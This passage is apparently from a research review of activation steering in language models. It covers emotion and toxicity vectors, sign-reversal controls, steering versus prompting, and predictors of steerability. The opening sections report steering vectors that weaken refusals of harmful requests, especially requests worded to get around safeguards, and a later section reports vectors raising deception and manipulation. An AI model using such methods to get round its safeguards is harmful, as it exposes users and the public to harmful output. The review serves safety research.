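Even an accurate score measures only the trait that the researchers meant to change. In *Psychological Steering in LLMs* (October 2025), Banayeeanzade, Tak and colleagues tested what else changes when a model writes with a given emotion. They added vectors for joy and anger to an 8-billion-parameter Llama model and evaluated its factuality, safety, fairness and privacy. They kept only methods whose output averaged at least four out of five for text quality, so incoherent writing is unlikely to explain the results.

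Steering toward either joy or anger made the model less likely to correct a false claim in a question. Joy also made it refuse fewer harmful requests and increased its bias on tests of stereotypes and preferences. Anger raised toxicity but had little effect on bias, and it made the model less likely to disclose private information. The researchers suggest that the model disclosed less because angry replies were shorter and more often refusals.

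Joy also weakened refusals when the researchers asked for it in a prompt instead of adding a vector, so the emotion itself is at least part of the cause. Contradicting someone or turning down a request may fit badly with a joyful tone. Joy is more specific than positive sentiment, so a general sentiment vector might not have the same effects. If it did, the usual measures of fluency and relevance would not detect them.

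A vector can also affect refusals when its target has no obvious connection with them. In *Analysing the Safety Pitfalls of Steering Vectors* (March 2026), Li, Fastowski and colleagues tested vectors for a range of behaviours on six models. Depending on the behaviour and the model, steering raised the share of harmful requests that the model answered by up to 57 percentage points or lowered it by up to 50. The change was usually below 15 points for plainly worded requests, and the largest changes came with requests worded to get around the model's safeguards.

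The researchers traced this to a refusal direction, the difference between a model's mean activations on harmful and harmless requests. Models refused more when a vector pointed partly along this direction and less when it pointed partly against it. In one set of tests, the overlap explained at least 85% of the variation between vectors in five of the six models, but almost none in the smallest. Removing the overlapping part from a vector reduced its effect on refusals.

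In *Could Inference-Time Interventions Preserve Alignment?* (August 2026), Li and Kasneci found that this correction, which removes a refusal direction computed in advance, was often too weak. They instead used gradient descent to learn which direction to remove from each steering vector, then restored the vector to its original length. The training objective rewarded refusals of harmful requests while limiting both changes to the intended behaviour and refusals of harmless requests. The table gives the percentage of harmful requests that each model answered, averaged over three behaviours and seven test conditions.

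| Model | Unsteered | Original vector | Refusal direction removed | Learned direction removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 24.5 | 35.0 | 33.6 | 15.7 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 9.0 | 26.8 | 18.8 | 7.5 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 1.5 | 12.5 | 10.8 | 2.3 |

Depending on the model, the corrected vectors produced an average of 88% to 113% of the original change in behaviour. On a test of harmless requests that look harmful, refusals rose by about four percentage points at most. So for these three behaviours, most of the damage to refusals came from a part of the vector that wasn't necessary for the intended effect.

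Neither safety study tested a sentiment or toxicity vector. Such vectors may also affect refusals, since removing a toxicity direction in *From Directions to Cones* made a model stop refusing outright. A detoxification method could conceivably make ordinary text politer while making the model more likely to comply with harmful requests, and neither a toxicity score nor perplexity on Wikipedia would reveal the increased compliance.

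### Reversing the sign

As a simple control, researchers add the vector at the chosen strength, then subtract it at the same strength. This helps to tell whether the vector changes the trait or merely disrupts the model. If it represents the trait, the score should rise in one case and fall in the other. If the score falls both times, it is more likely that any large change to the activations makes the model write text that the classifier scores lower.

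The two results can be split into a part that reverses with the sign and a part that doesn't:

reversible part = (score after adding − score after subtracting) / 2

shared part = (score after adding + score after subtracting) / 2 − unsteered score

Suppose a model has a toxicity score of 0.40. Subtracting a toxicity vector lowers it to 0.20, and adding the vector raises it to 0.50. The reversible part of the effect is half the gap between the two steered scores, or 0.15. The shared part is the average change from the original score, or −0.05. Most of the effect therefore depends on whether the vector is added or subtracted. If both changes had given 0.20, the reversible part would be zero and the shared part −0.20. This control works best on prompts with middling scores, because a score near zero or one has little room to move in one direction.

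*Inference-Time Toxicity Mitigation in Protein Language Models* (Fernández Burda, Aranguri and colleagues, 2026) shows why the control is needed. The model in this study writes amino acid sequences instead of words, and toxicity means that a protein is biologically poisonous, as in venom. The researchers computed the difference between the mean activations for toxic and non-toxic proteins, then either added this vector at every layer or removed each activation's component along it.

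Adding the direction and removing it both sharply lowered the predicted toxicity of the proteins, although adding it was expected to raise toxicity. The proteins also became less like natural ones, and a second model predicted that they would fold less reliably. Adding and removing the direction had the expected opposite effects only in the last layers. The researchers concluded that steering had disrupted the model in general. Linear classifiers could detect toxicity from the model's activations, so being able to detect it was not enough to control it.

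Removing a direction sets it to zero without pushing the other way, so this was not a strict reversal of the sign. Protein models may also respond differently from language models. But the problem could arise with any classifier that gives damaged output a low score, as may have happened with the incoherent samples Jorgensen and colleagues generated.

Sentiment researchers often run this control without calling it one, because they want to steer in both directions, as Radford and colleagues did with their sentiment unit. Sun and colleagues found both reversible and shared effects in one experiment. Valence ratings moved by about the same amount in opposite directions, so nearly all of that effect was reversible. Arousal rose in both steering directions, with a shared part of about 0.36 points and a reversible part of only 0.14.

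The evidence for toxicity is less complete. Duan and colleagues raised toxicity by making toxic neurons fire more strongly, which is close to a reversal, and removing random subspaces in their main experiment had almost no effect. The comparisons of detoxification methods described earlier, from ActAdd to GAPS, cover only changes meant to lower the score. They include perplexity, which would reveal severe disruption, but they don't show how much of each reduction would have reversed if the sign of the change had been flipped.

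The refusal studies tested both signs of the steering vector, with mixed results. In the two Qwen models that Li and Kasneci used, mainly the positive sign weakened refusals, as overlap with a refusal direction would predict. In Llama, both signs weakened refusals in most test conditions at the highest strength. Overlap alone can't explain the Llama result, because if one sign weakens refusals through overlap, the opposite sign should strengthen them.

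## Comparisons with prompting and across many behaviours

Testing whether sentiment and toxicity are easier to steer than other traits requires steering several traits in the same models with the same method. In *Beyond Multiple Choice*, Braun, Eickhoff and Bahrainian (2026) did this for four properties of summaries: sentiment, toxicity, topic and readability. Of the two coarse traits, sentiment moved easily in both directions, while toxicity hardly rose until the text was badly degraded.

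### Four properties of a summary

The researchers used 13 models from the Llama 3, Qwen 3 and Gemma 3 families, with 0.6 to 70 billion parameters. The models summarised chat conversations in one sentence, news articles in three and scientific papers in ten. For sentiment, toxicity and readability, the steering vector was a difference of means over 100 pairs of texts, which another language model had written to differ mainly in the target property. The researchers tried steering strengths from −5 to 5, usually on 250 texts each.

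The table gives average scores for the smallest Llama model on the news articles. The three middle columns show scores without steering, when the prompt asked for less of the property, did not mention it, or asked for more. When the property is readability, "more" means simpler language.

| Property | Strength −2 | Strength −1 | Prompt for less | Neutral prompt | Prompt for more | Strength 1 | Strength 2 |
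|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sentiment (−1 to 1) | −0.55 | −0.30 | −0.30 | −0.08 | 0.27 | 0.20 | 0.79 |
| Toxicity (0 to 1) | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.01 | 0.27 |
| Topic (0 to 1) | 0.02 | 0.10 | 0.13 | 0.14 | 0.16 | 0.16 | 0.25 |
| School grade level | 14.3 | 13.7 | 15.2 | 12.6 | 10.4 | 10.2 | 11.1 |

At a strength of 1, steering changed sentiment about as much as a prompt did, and at 2 far more. Toxicity stayed at zero until the strength reached 2. The 0.27 in the table is the score from the Toxic-BERT classifier, while a second classifier scored the same summaries at 0.04. The paper's summary figure of 0.10 averages these two scores with a severe toxicity score, which stayed at zero.

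### Why toxicity was harder to induce

Braun and colleagues think the likely reason is safety training, which teaches models not to write abuse. In the 8-billion-parameter Llama model, too, only strengths of 2 and above produced toxic text, which was mostly repeated swearwords. This fits the earlier finding that preference training moves activations away from the region where toxic neurons fire. But the researchers report no comparison with versions of the same models without safety training, which would test the explanation directly.

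The task may also be responsible. A news article nearly always contains good and bad details that a summary can stress, but it rarely gives a reason to insult anyone. A result from a 3-billion-parameter Llama model favours this explanation, since toxicity rose strongly at moderate steering strengths only when the prompt also asked for toxic language. Such a request should, if anything, make a safety-trained model more cautious, but it also provides the reason for insults that the article lacks.

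A third possibility is that the strengths are not comparable because the two vectors differ in magnitude. The toxic examples were several sentences long, while the sentiment examples were single sentences. If the toxicity vector were larger, the generated text would break down at a lower strength, as it did in the 8-billion-parameter Llama model, where quality fell sharply above a strength of 1 for toxicity but held up to about 1.5 for sentiment. Rescaling both vectors to the same magnitude would show whether this matters.

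The result also applies only to increasing toxicity. The unsteered summaries already scored close to zero, unlike the texts in the detoxification benchmarks, so subtracting the toxicity vector could not lower the score even if it can reduce toxicity in other texts. Steering may therefore reduce toxicity fairly easily even if inducing it is hard.

Subtracting the vector did have a visible effect in one printed example, where the smallest Llama model turned an article about household energy bills into rambling text about "positive", "happy" and "supportive" relationships. Duan and colleagues had found no friendly opposite when they reversed their toxicity directions. The contrast texts probably explain the difference, because Braun and colleagues paired each toxic text with a neutral or constructive version of the same content.

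### Invented facts and repetition

In all the models, steering strengths beyond 2 in either direction badly damaged the summaries. Braun and colleagues report that the model first invents facts that suit the target property and then, at higher strengths, repeats words associated with it. Larger models withstood stronger steering before either happened.

One of their examples is an article about the airline Finnair, which had claimed not to fly over Ukraine. In the unsteered summary, the airline had to withdraw the claim after criticism on social media. In the summary steered with the positive sentiment vector at a strength of 1.5, the airline "was praised for its efforts to reassure passengers". A sentiment classifier would count this as a success, even though the steered summary replaces the criticism with praise.

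People checked 25 news summaries per setting for contradictions of the article. In the smallest Llama model, they found 4 without steering, 10 when steering towards negative sentiment at a strength of 1.5 and 9 when steering towards positive sentiment. Steering for readability gave 7 and 5. In the 8-billion-parameter model, sentiment steering raised the count from 1 to 3 in one direction and to 4 in the other. The samples are too small to establish exact rates, but the increase appears in both models and in both directions.

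Steering for sentiment probably causes more invention than steering for readability because sentiment is tied to the facts. A writer can explain a plane crash in simple or difficult words without changing what happened, but can't make the account cheerful for long without leaving something out or making something up. How positive a summary can accurately be therefore depends on what the article reports, but a fixed vector is the same for every article.

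Braun and colleagues also tried a simple form of conditional steering. At each token, they measured how far the activation lay along the line from the average negative example to the average positive one, and added the steering vector only if the activation was not already past the positive average. For Gemma 3 with 4 billion parameters, this reduced the damage to the text but also weakened the effect. They compared the two versions at the same strength rather than at the same effect, so the gain in quality may come from steering less.

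### Whether steering does better than a prompt

In the summarisation study, steering gave stronger control than prompting in small models and about equal control in large ones. Prompting hardly affected the quality of the text. Large models follow instructions better, so steering's advantage over prompting shrinks as models improve.

Combining steering with prompting gave the strongest control. With a prompt encouraging the target sentiment, Braun and colleagues moved the sentiment of summaries by a 12-billion-parameter Gemma model to about 0.5 in either direction at a steering strength of 0.5, while steering alone needed a strength of about 1.5. However, they switched from a neutral prompt to the encouraging one as soon as the strength rose above zero, so much of the change between strengths of 0 and 0.5 may come from the prompt. Comparing the combination with the encouraging prompt alone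 would isolate the vector's effect.

The combination also made the damage worse at higher strengths. This mattered little for sentiment, because a small strength was enough. The paper is not entirely consistent about toxicity. According to the main text, the combination can produce toxic summaries without a complete breakdown in quality, but an appendix describes toxicity as the one property that can't be changed much without prohibitive damage. The same appendix describes the damage as unacceptable at strengths of 1.5 and above, so any usable range lies below that.

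Other comparisons have favoured prompting more clearly. Wu, Arora and colleagues (2025) built *AxBench*, a benchmark for steering two Gemma 2 models towards many concepts. Prompting beat every other existing method they tested, and fine-tuning came second. Sparse autoencoders, networks that break activations into separate features, did poorly.

Jørgensen and Hansen (2026), in *Steering LLMs?*, dispute that last result. When they used labelled data to select and label the autoencoders' features, steering with those features came close to the benchmark's reference score for LoRA, a form of fine-tuning that trains only a small set of added weights. How a researcher chooses the direction can therefore decide whether a steering method looks useless or competitive. This is a reason for caution about calling a trait unsteerable after one attempt, but prompting still performs better.

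These comparisons are research experiments on open-weight models, not reports from products. They give a company little reason to control a large model's tone with a fixed vector instead of a good prompt, although a mild vector might strengthen the prompt. Zeng, Emami and Choi (2026) studied 53 traits in *What Models Express, Suppress, and Resist* and advise against steering models directly in therapy, education or other high-stakes settings without expert review, human oversight and further testing.

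### Fifty behaviours in one model

*Steering Latent Traits, Not Learned Facts* (Bas and Novak, 2025) compares steering with prompting on 50 behaviours in Llama 3.1 8B. The behaviours fall into five categories: style cues such as double spacing, stock characters such as pirates, personality traits, misaligned behaviours such as deception, and public figures such as Marie Curie. No category is specifically about sentiment or toxicity.

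For each behaviour, the researchers wrote five prompts that encouraged it and five that encouraged its opposite or neutral behaviour, paired each with 20 questions, and took the difference of means at layer 15. GPT-4.1 then judged how strongly the answers showed the behaviour, on a scale from 0 to 100. The paper gives these averages for four of the five categories:

| Category | Steering | Prompting the same model |
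|---|---|---|
| Personality traits | 90.8 | 87.9 |
| Misaligned behaviours | 71.3 | 69.4 |
| Stock characters | 67.1 | 88.7 |
| Public figures | 51.4 | 89.1 |

Bas and Novak conclude that steering can strengthen dispositions a model already has but can't supply knowledge. To answer as Marie Curie, a model has to recall facts about her life and work, and a prompt that names her makes those facts available. A steering vector may change the style of the answer without making them available.

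Averaged over all behaviours, relevance to the question fell to 44.0 with steering, compared with about 80 for prompting, and coherence fell to 49.3, compared with about 88. A poor answer can therefore still have a high trait score. This is a particular problem for the tendency to make things up, which the researchers count among the most steerable behaviours because it scored more than 60 points higher with steering than with prompting. Answers that drift off the question often contain unsupported statements whatever the vector was meant to do, as the invented facts in the sentiment experiment illustrate. Steering with a random vector of the same length would show how much of the increase comes from general disruption.

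The score of 90.8 for personality traits is also hard to interpret without a score for the unsteered model, because the traits include agreeableness and conscientiousness, which an assistant model probably already shows.

A more serious problem is that the categories rank differently in two parts of the paper. In a separate experiment, Bas and Novak tried strengths from 1 to 20. Trait scores peaked at low to moderate strengths and then fell. Stock characters and style cues had the highest peaks, while personality traits and misaligned behaviours had lower peaks and declined sooner. In the final averages, however, personality traits score highest and stock characters score below misaligned behaviours, a reversal the paper does not explain.

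The difference affects the question of coarseness because only one of the two sets of results supports the idea that simple behaviours are easier to steer. Before running the experiments, the researchers ranked their categories from simplest to most complex: style cues, stock characters, personality traits, misaligned behaviours and public figures. The results at different strengths broadly follow this order, but the final averages do not. The poor result for public figures is the study's safest finding because it is the only one that appears in both.

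### Averages that hide failures

An average score can also conceal inputs on which steering backfires. Tan, Chanin and colleagues (2024), in *Analysing the Generalisation and Reliability of Steering Vectors*, showed this in two older chat models, using 40 sets of multiple-choice questions about personas, AI risk, sycophancy and truthfulness. They measured how much the model's preference for the target answer changed as they raised the strength from −1.5 to 1.5, and called the slope of the best-fitting line steerability:

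preference = score of target answer − score of other answer

steerability = change in preference per unit of steering strength

Suppose steering strengths of −1, 0 and 1 give preferences of 0, 1 and 2 on one question, for a slope of 1. On another question they give 1.5, 1 and 0.5, for a slope of −0.5. The average slope is 0.25, so the vector seems to have a weak effect, although it pushed the second answer the wrong way. In several question sets, nearly half the inputs moved in the wrong direction.

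Part of the variation came from how the answers were labelled. In some sets, the vector worked better when the target answer was A, and in others when it was B, even though the researchers had balanced the labels in the training examples. A similar problem could affect generated text. A sentiment vector might work well on short reviews or restaurant reviews and badly on others, even if its average success rate is decent.

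Tan and colleagues also found that steerability depended mostly on the dataset. Question sets that were easy to steer in one model tended to be easy in the other. This supports the idea that some traits are easier to steer than others, although it could also mean that some datasets are better made. For the sets that resisted steering, they suggest that the examples may have been too few or too poor, that the model may not represent the behaviour linearly, or that it may treat what people call one behaviour as several.

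None of the 40 sets measures sentiment or toxicity in generated text. To run the same check on reviews, researchers could generate many continuations of each review with and without steering, then report the share of reviews for which steering moved the average sentiment the wrong way. A low share would be better evidence than a high average that sentiment is easy to steer.

### What predicts success

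It would help to know which vectors are likely to fail before generating thousands of texts. Bas and Novak expected steering to work better where the positive and negative examples were further apart, but found almost no correlation (−0.045) across their 50 behaviours. It is not entirely clear what they measured, because the paper describes the separation once as a difference between activations and once as a difference between the trait scores of the two sets of examples.

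Bhattarai and Alhanai (2026), in *Signatures of Steerability in Activation Space of Language Models*, found a strong relation when they divided the separation by the spread of the examples:

signal-to-noise ratio = squared length of steering vector / (variance of positive examples + variance of negative examples)

If the averages of the two sets are 2 apart, the squared length of the steering vector is 4. When each set has a variance of 1, the ratio is 4/2, or 2. When each has a variance of 8, the ratio is 4/16, or 0.25. The steering vector has the same length in both cases, so its length alone doesn't show that the two sets overlap heavily in the second.

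Across six models and 38 sets of questions about personas, truthfulness and safety, the ratio had a correlation of 0.76 with the measure of steerability that Tan and colleagues introduced. The correlation changed little when the researchers controlled for the dataset or the layer. Some of it could result from how the two quantities are defined, because a longer vector gives a higher ratio and, unless the researchers rescaled the vectors, also pushes the activations further at each strength. But the average cosine between the steering vector and the individual contrasts it was made from doesn't depend on the vector's length, and it predicted steerability nearly as well, with correlations of 0.63 to 0.82 in the six models.

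A high average cosine means that the contrasts agree on a direction, which averaging needs in order to work. *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2026), Braun's master's thesis, also reports that steering had larger effects and backfired on fewer inputs where the contrasts agreed more. For sentiment, Du and colleagues found 17% to 30% of squared length along a shared direction, which corresponds to a cosine of roughly 0.41 to 0.55.

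Bhattarai and Alhanai also built artificial activations with a known trait direction and other features mixed in as noise. The signal-to-noise ratio correlated strongly (0.91) with how closely the difference of means matched the true direction, and much more weakly with the number of other active features. This suggests that vectors often fail because the examples yield the wrong direction. If so, a trait could look unsteerable in one study and steerable in another with cleaner examples.

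The conflict with Bas and Novak is only partly resolved. They scored free text, while Bhattarai and Alhanai measured the preference between two fixed answers, and a vector that reliably changes that preference could still ruin generated text. The later result is also a correlation. Nobody has yet shown that deliberately improving the ratio, for example by rewriting the contrast texts, improves steering.

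### Traits the model already shows

The study of 53 traits by Zeng and colleagues adds the question of how strongly a model shows a trait before anyone steers it. They tested Qwen3-8B and OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b on general traits and on behaviours relevant to therapy, primary teaching and work as an agent. A language model judged each trait on a scale from 0 to 100, and the researchers sorted the traits by the unsteered score and by the gain at the highest strength, 2.5:

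- A trait is natural if it starts at 70 or more and gains no more than 10 points.
- It is steerable if it starts below 70 and gains at least 10.
- It is intractable if it starts below 70 and gains less, or if the model won't produce the examples needed to make a vector.

In Qwen, 28 traits were steerable, 24 natural and one intractable. In gpt-oss-20b, 18 were steerable, 29 natural and five intractable. These counts for gpt-oss-20b exclude the trait "evil", because the model refused to write examples of it. The researchers later steered gpt-oss-20b with an "evil" vector made a different way, which raised the score considerably, although the model still refused some requests. For this trait, safety training had mainly blocked the usual way of making the vector.

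The traits closest to toxicity were easy to induce. Steering raised the impoliteness score by 41 points in Qwen, more than for any other trait except hyperbole, and impoliteness was also steerable in gpt-oss-20b. Optimism, the trait closest to positive sentiment, was borderline in gpt-oss-20b, where its score started at 76 and rose by 10.3 points. Empathy was natural in both models, and steering towards it in gpt-oss-20b lowered its score by 8 points.

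A psychologist who had not seen the results judged which of the 17 therapy-related traits were desirable. Six of the seven desirable traits were natural in both models, and none of the ten undesirable traits was. Steering therefore mostly added behaviour that training had discouraged or left out.

The unsteered score alone predicted the researchers' label for 92.5% of traits in Qwen and 88.5% in gpt-oss-20b. Some of this accuracy is expected because the unsteered score is part of the label's definition. A trait that starts at 95 can't gain more than 5 points, so it counts as natural however strongly the vector acts. The label shows how much room a trait has to rise. Testing whether the vector controls the trait would also require subtracting the vector to see whether the score falls, which Zeng and colleagues did not do systematically.

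They also used no random or shuffled vectors as controls, and gpt-oss-20b judged its own answers. As in the study of 50 behaviours, making things up was among the most steerable traits in Qwen, so general disruption may again account for some of the gain.

### Coarseness and the alternatives

Coarseness does not predict success well in these studies. Steering easily induced impoliteness and hyperbole, which are broad properties of a text, but it also easily induced some behaviours that depend heavily on the other person. Enmeshment, in which a therapist takes on the client's feelings and point of view, rose by 37 points in Qwen. Excessive validation, or agreeing with a client who needed a gentle challenge, rose by 35 in gpt-oss-20b. However, Zeng and colleagues scored answers to single questions, where gushing language may be enough to make a reply look enmeshed. Toxicity is as coarse as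 impoliteness, but it was the only property that Braun and colleagues could not induce in fluent summaries by steering alone.

Dependence on specific knowledge is a better predictor of failure, at least for public figures. But it can't explain a difference between sentiment, toxicity and emotional support, since none of them requires a model to recall a person's biography.

The starting score explains part of the pattern. The news summaries started close to neutral on sentiment, so the score could move far in either direction. Empathy starts high in assistant models, so it has little room to rise and could wrongly appear resistant to steering. But room to move isn't enough, because toxicity in the summaries started at zero and still did not rise at moderate strengths.

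That leaves safety training, for which the evidence conflicts. Bas and Novak used steering to raise deception, manipulation and other misaligned behaviours in Llama 3.1 8B slightly above the level that prompting reached, while the 8-billion-parameter model in the summarisation study resisted toxicity. Safety training may suppress abusive language more thoroughly than deception, or open questions may leave more room for misaligned responses than summarising a news article does. Researchers could test these explanations by applying the same toxicity vector to one model, before and after safety training, as it writes summaries and answers open questions.

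## Experiments on emotional support

Good emotional support often has a positive tone, but an experiment on support has to show more than that the replies became warmer. The person replying has to recognise whether the other person needs support, since "I'm at the hospital" may come from a patient or from a nurse starting a shift. The reply also has to match the size of the problem, because sympathy that suits a bereavement would seem mocking if someone had missed a bus. Sometimes the reply has to stay sombre. If someone writes "the vet says there's nothing more they can do", a good friend might answer "oh no, that's awful, shall I come over?", which a sentiment classifier would probably label negative.

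### Choosing a layer and a stretch of text

The same team has published two studies of steering directly for emotional support. In the smaller one, *Conversations*, Chebrolu, Yeo and Jaidka (2025) steered the base version of Llama 3.1 8B, which Meta had not trained to follow instructions, as it continued real text-message conversations. With a vector for emotional support, the score for joy words rose from 0.125 to 0.135 and for positive words from 0.230 to 0.249. The score for fear words rose from 0.057 to 0.063, a proportionally larger increase. No people rated the replies, and a word count can't show whether a reply sympathizes with a frightened friend, as in "that sounds scary", or frightens the friend further. First-person pronouns also became more common. The researchers took this as a sign of personal engagement, but replies that turn to the writer's own troubles would also use more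 of these pronouns.

The larger study, *From Passive to Persuasive*, calls its method STAR (Steering via Attribution and Representation). It uses the same model family, conversations and basic approach as the smaller study, and adds human ratings, comparisons with other methods and multi-turn conversations. Chebrolu and colleagues first look for where in the model empathy has its strongest causal influence. They use 64 short probes, some about empathy and some about negotiation, that can each be completed with a single word. In one probe, a person mentions floods that destroyed entire villages and the other person begins "That's". The empathetic completion is "devastating". In another, a child has died in a protest, and the unfeeling completion is "fine". In the printed examples, the empathetic words are all negative and the unfeeling words are all positive.

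To find the influential activations, the researchers use attribution patching, a fast approximation of activation patching. Ordinary patching needs a separate run of the model for every activation it replaces. Attribution patching runs the model on two paired prompts and then calculates a gradient, which gives the slope of the result with respect to every activation at once. The result here is the score of the empathetic word minus the score of the unfeeling one:

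estimated effect = (activation in the empathetic run − activation in the other run) × gradient

If an activation is 3 in the first run and 1 in the second, and the gradient is 0.5, copying the first value into the second run should raise the result by about 1. This estimate assumes that the gradient stays the same between 1 and 3, so it can be wrong when the difference between the activations is large.

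Chebrolu and colleagues added up the estimates for all the attention heads in each layer. Layer 2 had the highest total for emotional support, at 3.84, which was 2.63 more than the second-highest. Layer 3 had the highest total for emotional disclosure, meaning talk about one's own feelings. For both, nearly all the influence came from the last 15 tokens of the probe. The researchers concluded that a model's empathy depends on the immediate conversational context.

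The design of the probes may have produced this pattern. Each probe is 50 tokens long and starts with a 35-token instruction, so only the last 15 tokens are the exchange itself. In this type of transformer, the activations at each token depend only on that token and the ones before it. If the instruction is the same in both runs, the activations at its tokens are also the same, and their estimated effect is zero regardless of how the model processes empathy. In a real conversation, the last 15 tokens might cover half of one long message or three short ones.

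The early layer may also reflect the wording of the probes. The two prompts in a pair use different words, and early activations seem to represent mostly individual words, as Tigges and colleagues found with negated sentiment. A layer can matter a great deal for distinguishing "floods" from another topic even if other layers determine how the model responds.

### What goes into the support vector

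The steering vector is the difference between the mean activations for supportive and dismissive replies. The researchers wrote one supportive reply, beginning "That sounds really tough", and one dismissive reply, beginning "Okay, that event occurred." GPT-4 then wrote at least ten more of each. STAR computes the vector at the chosen layer, multiplies it by 2 and adds it at the last 15 tokens. The paper sometimes describes these tokens as the end of the prompt and sometimes as the end of the output.

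The dismissive seed is cold, stiff and oddly formal. If GPT-4 followed its style, the vector contains a shift towards casual conversation as well as sympathy. The examples also don't show when sympathy is appropriate. All the supportive texts are warm and all the dismissive ones are cold, but none is an example of misplaced warmth, such as a sympathetic reply to someone who only asked what time a film starts.

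The choice of strength biases the method further towards positivity. On 100 conversations set aside for choosing it, Chebrolu and colleagues used a sentiment classifier to score how positive the replies were, and measured how much perplexity rose. Without steering, the average probability of positive sentiment was 0.50 and perplexity was 18. At a strength of 2, they were 0.92 and 55. At 2.5, positivity peaked at 0.96, but perplexity climbed to 90, so they settled on 2. They describe the loss of fluency at this strength as moderate, although perplexity had tripled.

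The right answer in the probes is "devastating", a word that a classifier rewarding positive sentiment would penalise. The first stage of STAR therefore looks for the layer that favours appropriate negative words, while the last stage picks the steering strength that makes replies positive. The strength might have been lower if it had been chosen for how well the replies suited the messages they answered.

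### What the raters preferred

Three people rated 200 replies from 1 to 5 on content, fit with the conversation, emotional quality and naturalness, without knowing how the model had produced each reply. Emotional quality is the closest measure of emotional support, since it covers whether the tone matches the situation and whether its intensity is proportionate. The table omits the content ratings, but the overall score includes them.

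| Condition | Replies | Fit with context | Emotional quality | Naturalness | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One reply, STAR | 46 | 3.38 | 3.50 | 3.50 | 3.53 |
| One reply, global steering | 17 | 2.47 | 2.61 | 2.85 | 2.76 |
| One reply, unsteered | 13 | 2.42 | 2.38 | 2.38 | 2.54 |
| One reply, supportive prompt | 12 | 2.12 | 2.22 | 2.00 | 2.20 |
| Several turns, both steered | 38 | 3.33 | 3.39 | 3.41 | 3.44 |
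| Several turns, only first steered | 20 | 3.38 | 3.18 | 3.88 | 3.37 |
| Several turns, only second steered | 20 | 3.25 | 3.05 | 2.88 | 3.16 |
| Several turns, unsteered | 24 | 3.00 | 3.07 | 3.19 | 3.08 |
| Several turns, supportive prompt | 10 | 3.35 | 3.13 | 2.90 | 3.21 |

For single replies, STAR has the highest score in every column. Its overall lead over global steering and over the supportive prompt remained statistically significant after the researchers corrected for 30 comparisons, but its 0.99-point lead over the unsteered model was no longer significant. There were only 13 unsteered replies, and even the uncorrected figures are consistent with a true gain of anywhere from almost zero to nearly two points. So the ratings do not firmly establish the most basic claim, that steering improved the model's replies. In multi-turn conversations, no difference between any two conditions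 came close to significance.

The researchers generated a steered and an unsteered reply to each message, so raters could have compared the two directly. The researchers instead analyzed the groups as independent samples, so differences between easy and hard messages add noise. Direct comparison could have given more precise results from the same amount of rating.

The comparison with global steering has a different problem, which is that the two methods differ in several ways at once. In this study, global steering adds the vector computed at one early layer to every token at all 32 layers. The residual stream has received 32 copies by the last layer, and a vector from layer 2 may have a different effect at layer 20. STAR's advantage could therefore come from choosing the right layer, choosing the right tokens or adding far less. Adding the vector to every token at layer 2 alone would test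 the choice of tokens, and adding a vector computed at another layer to the same 15 tokens would test the choice of layer.

The supportive prompt did worst, below even the unsteered model. This conflicts with most other comparisons of steering and prompting, but those mostly used models trained to follow instructions. The smaller study used the base model, and the model's name in STAR's paper lacks the "Instruct" label that Meta gives to the instruction-trained version. A base model may treat a paragraph about being an emotionally intelligent partner as text to continue. In the test of different strengths, adding the prompt changed neither positivity nor perplexity, which fits this explanation.

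STAR raised emotional quality and naturalness by 1.12 points each, and content by 0.81. A vector specific to emotional support should have raised emotional quality most. Equal gains would fit a vector that mainly made a base model write more conversationally, but the samples are too small to tell which explanation is right.

### Repetition, invented events and too much warmth

Chebrolu and colleagues describe three ways steered replies failed. In the first, the model repeated its own previous message word for word, although the other person had just asked it not to brush them off. In the second, it answered an update about beach plans with an invented story about men who had been drinking all day. In the third, it was too warm, writing "You have grown up into such an amazing person" in a casual exchange about sledding with roommates.

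Only the third failure clearly points to the support vector. Base models often repeat themselves and invent events even without steering, and the paper doesn't report how often each failure occurred in steered and unsteered replies. The researchers nevertheless treat all three as limits of the linear approach. They propose adapting both the contrast texts and the steering strength to the state of the conversation.

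One of the best-rated steered replies was "Sorry, I forgot about your class", and another confirmed plans for a walk. These are good text messages, but few people would call them emotional support. Many of the conversations are about everyday arrangements, so an average over all of them mixes conversations that call for support with ones that don't. Scoring the two groups separately would be more informative, because a good method should change the replies where support is needed and mostly leave the others alone.

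### Gains that also appeared without steering

The automatic scores for single replies changed very little. Net positive vocabulary rose by 0.014, and an "empathy" score, which averages seven word categories including helping, listening, healing and nervousness, rose by 0.011. With 11,002 conversations, even changes this small are statistically significant, but that does not mean a reader would notice them.

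The changes look far more impressive in the multi-turn experiment. A second model, Mistral-7B-Instruct, played a friend who had a problem and wanted connection rather than advice, and Llama replied twice. Chebrolu and colleagues report that the share of positive replies rose from 0.33 in the baseline to about 0.78, and the share expressing gratitude rose from 0.19 to between 0.64 and 0.68. They cite these gains as evidence that the support vector transfers to new conversations and that its effects grow from turn to turn.

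However, the share of positive replies was about 0.78 both when the researchers steered the two replies and when they steered neither. Subtracting the baseline from each condition makes both look like gains, but the baseline cancels when one compares them:

effect of steering = share with both replies steered − share with neither steered ≈ 0.78 − 0.78 = 0

For gratitude, the difference in the same comparison is at most about 0.04. The large gains must therefore come from something that the two conditions share and the baseline lacks. A simulated partner who keeps responding could be enough to produce them, since two language models in conversation may start thanking each other. The paper describes the baseline as unsteered in one passage and steered in another, so it is unclear which it was.

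This also undermines the claim that the effect on politeness was about 20 times larger over several turns than in one reply. The multi-turn figure is the rise from the baseline, which occurred with or without the vector. The researchers also claim that steering the first reply affects later ones, which they call "representational momentum". Their evidence is mainly that conversations in which they steered only the first reply scored 3.88 for naturalness, compared with 3.19 for unsteered conversations. With 20 and 24 replies, this difference isn't significant even before correction.

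The vectors did affect the model's output in the negotiation experiment, where the researchers directly compared steered and unsteered buyers over several turns. Steering raised the share of buyers' messages containing gratitude from 18% to 51% and apologies from 10% to 36%. It did not significantly change how often the two sides reached agreement or the price they agreed on. Nobody measured an equivalent outcome for emotional support, such as whether the person with the problem felt understood.

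### Support or general positivity

Chebrolu and colleagues conclude that empathy, like sentiment, corresponds to an approximately linear direction. Their reasons are that one layer stood out clearly in the attribution results, and that a vector made from a few texts changed replies in conversations that weren't used to make it. But a prominent layer shows where information matters, not whether it is represented linearly. A nonlinear process could also begin at layer 2. The multi-turn evidence for transfer disappears when the unsteered condition is the baseline.

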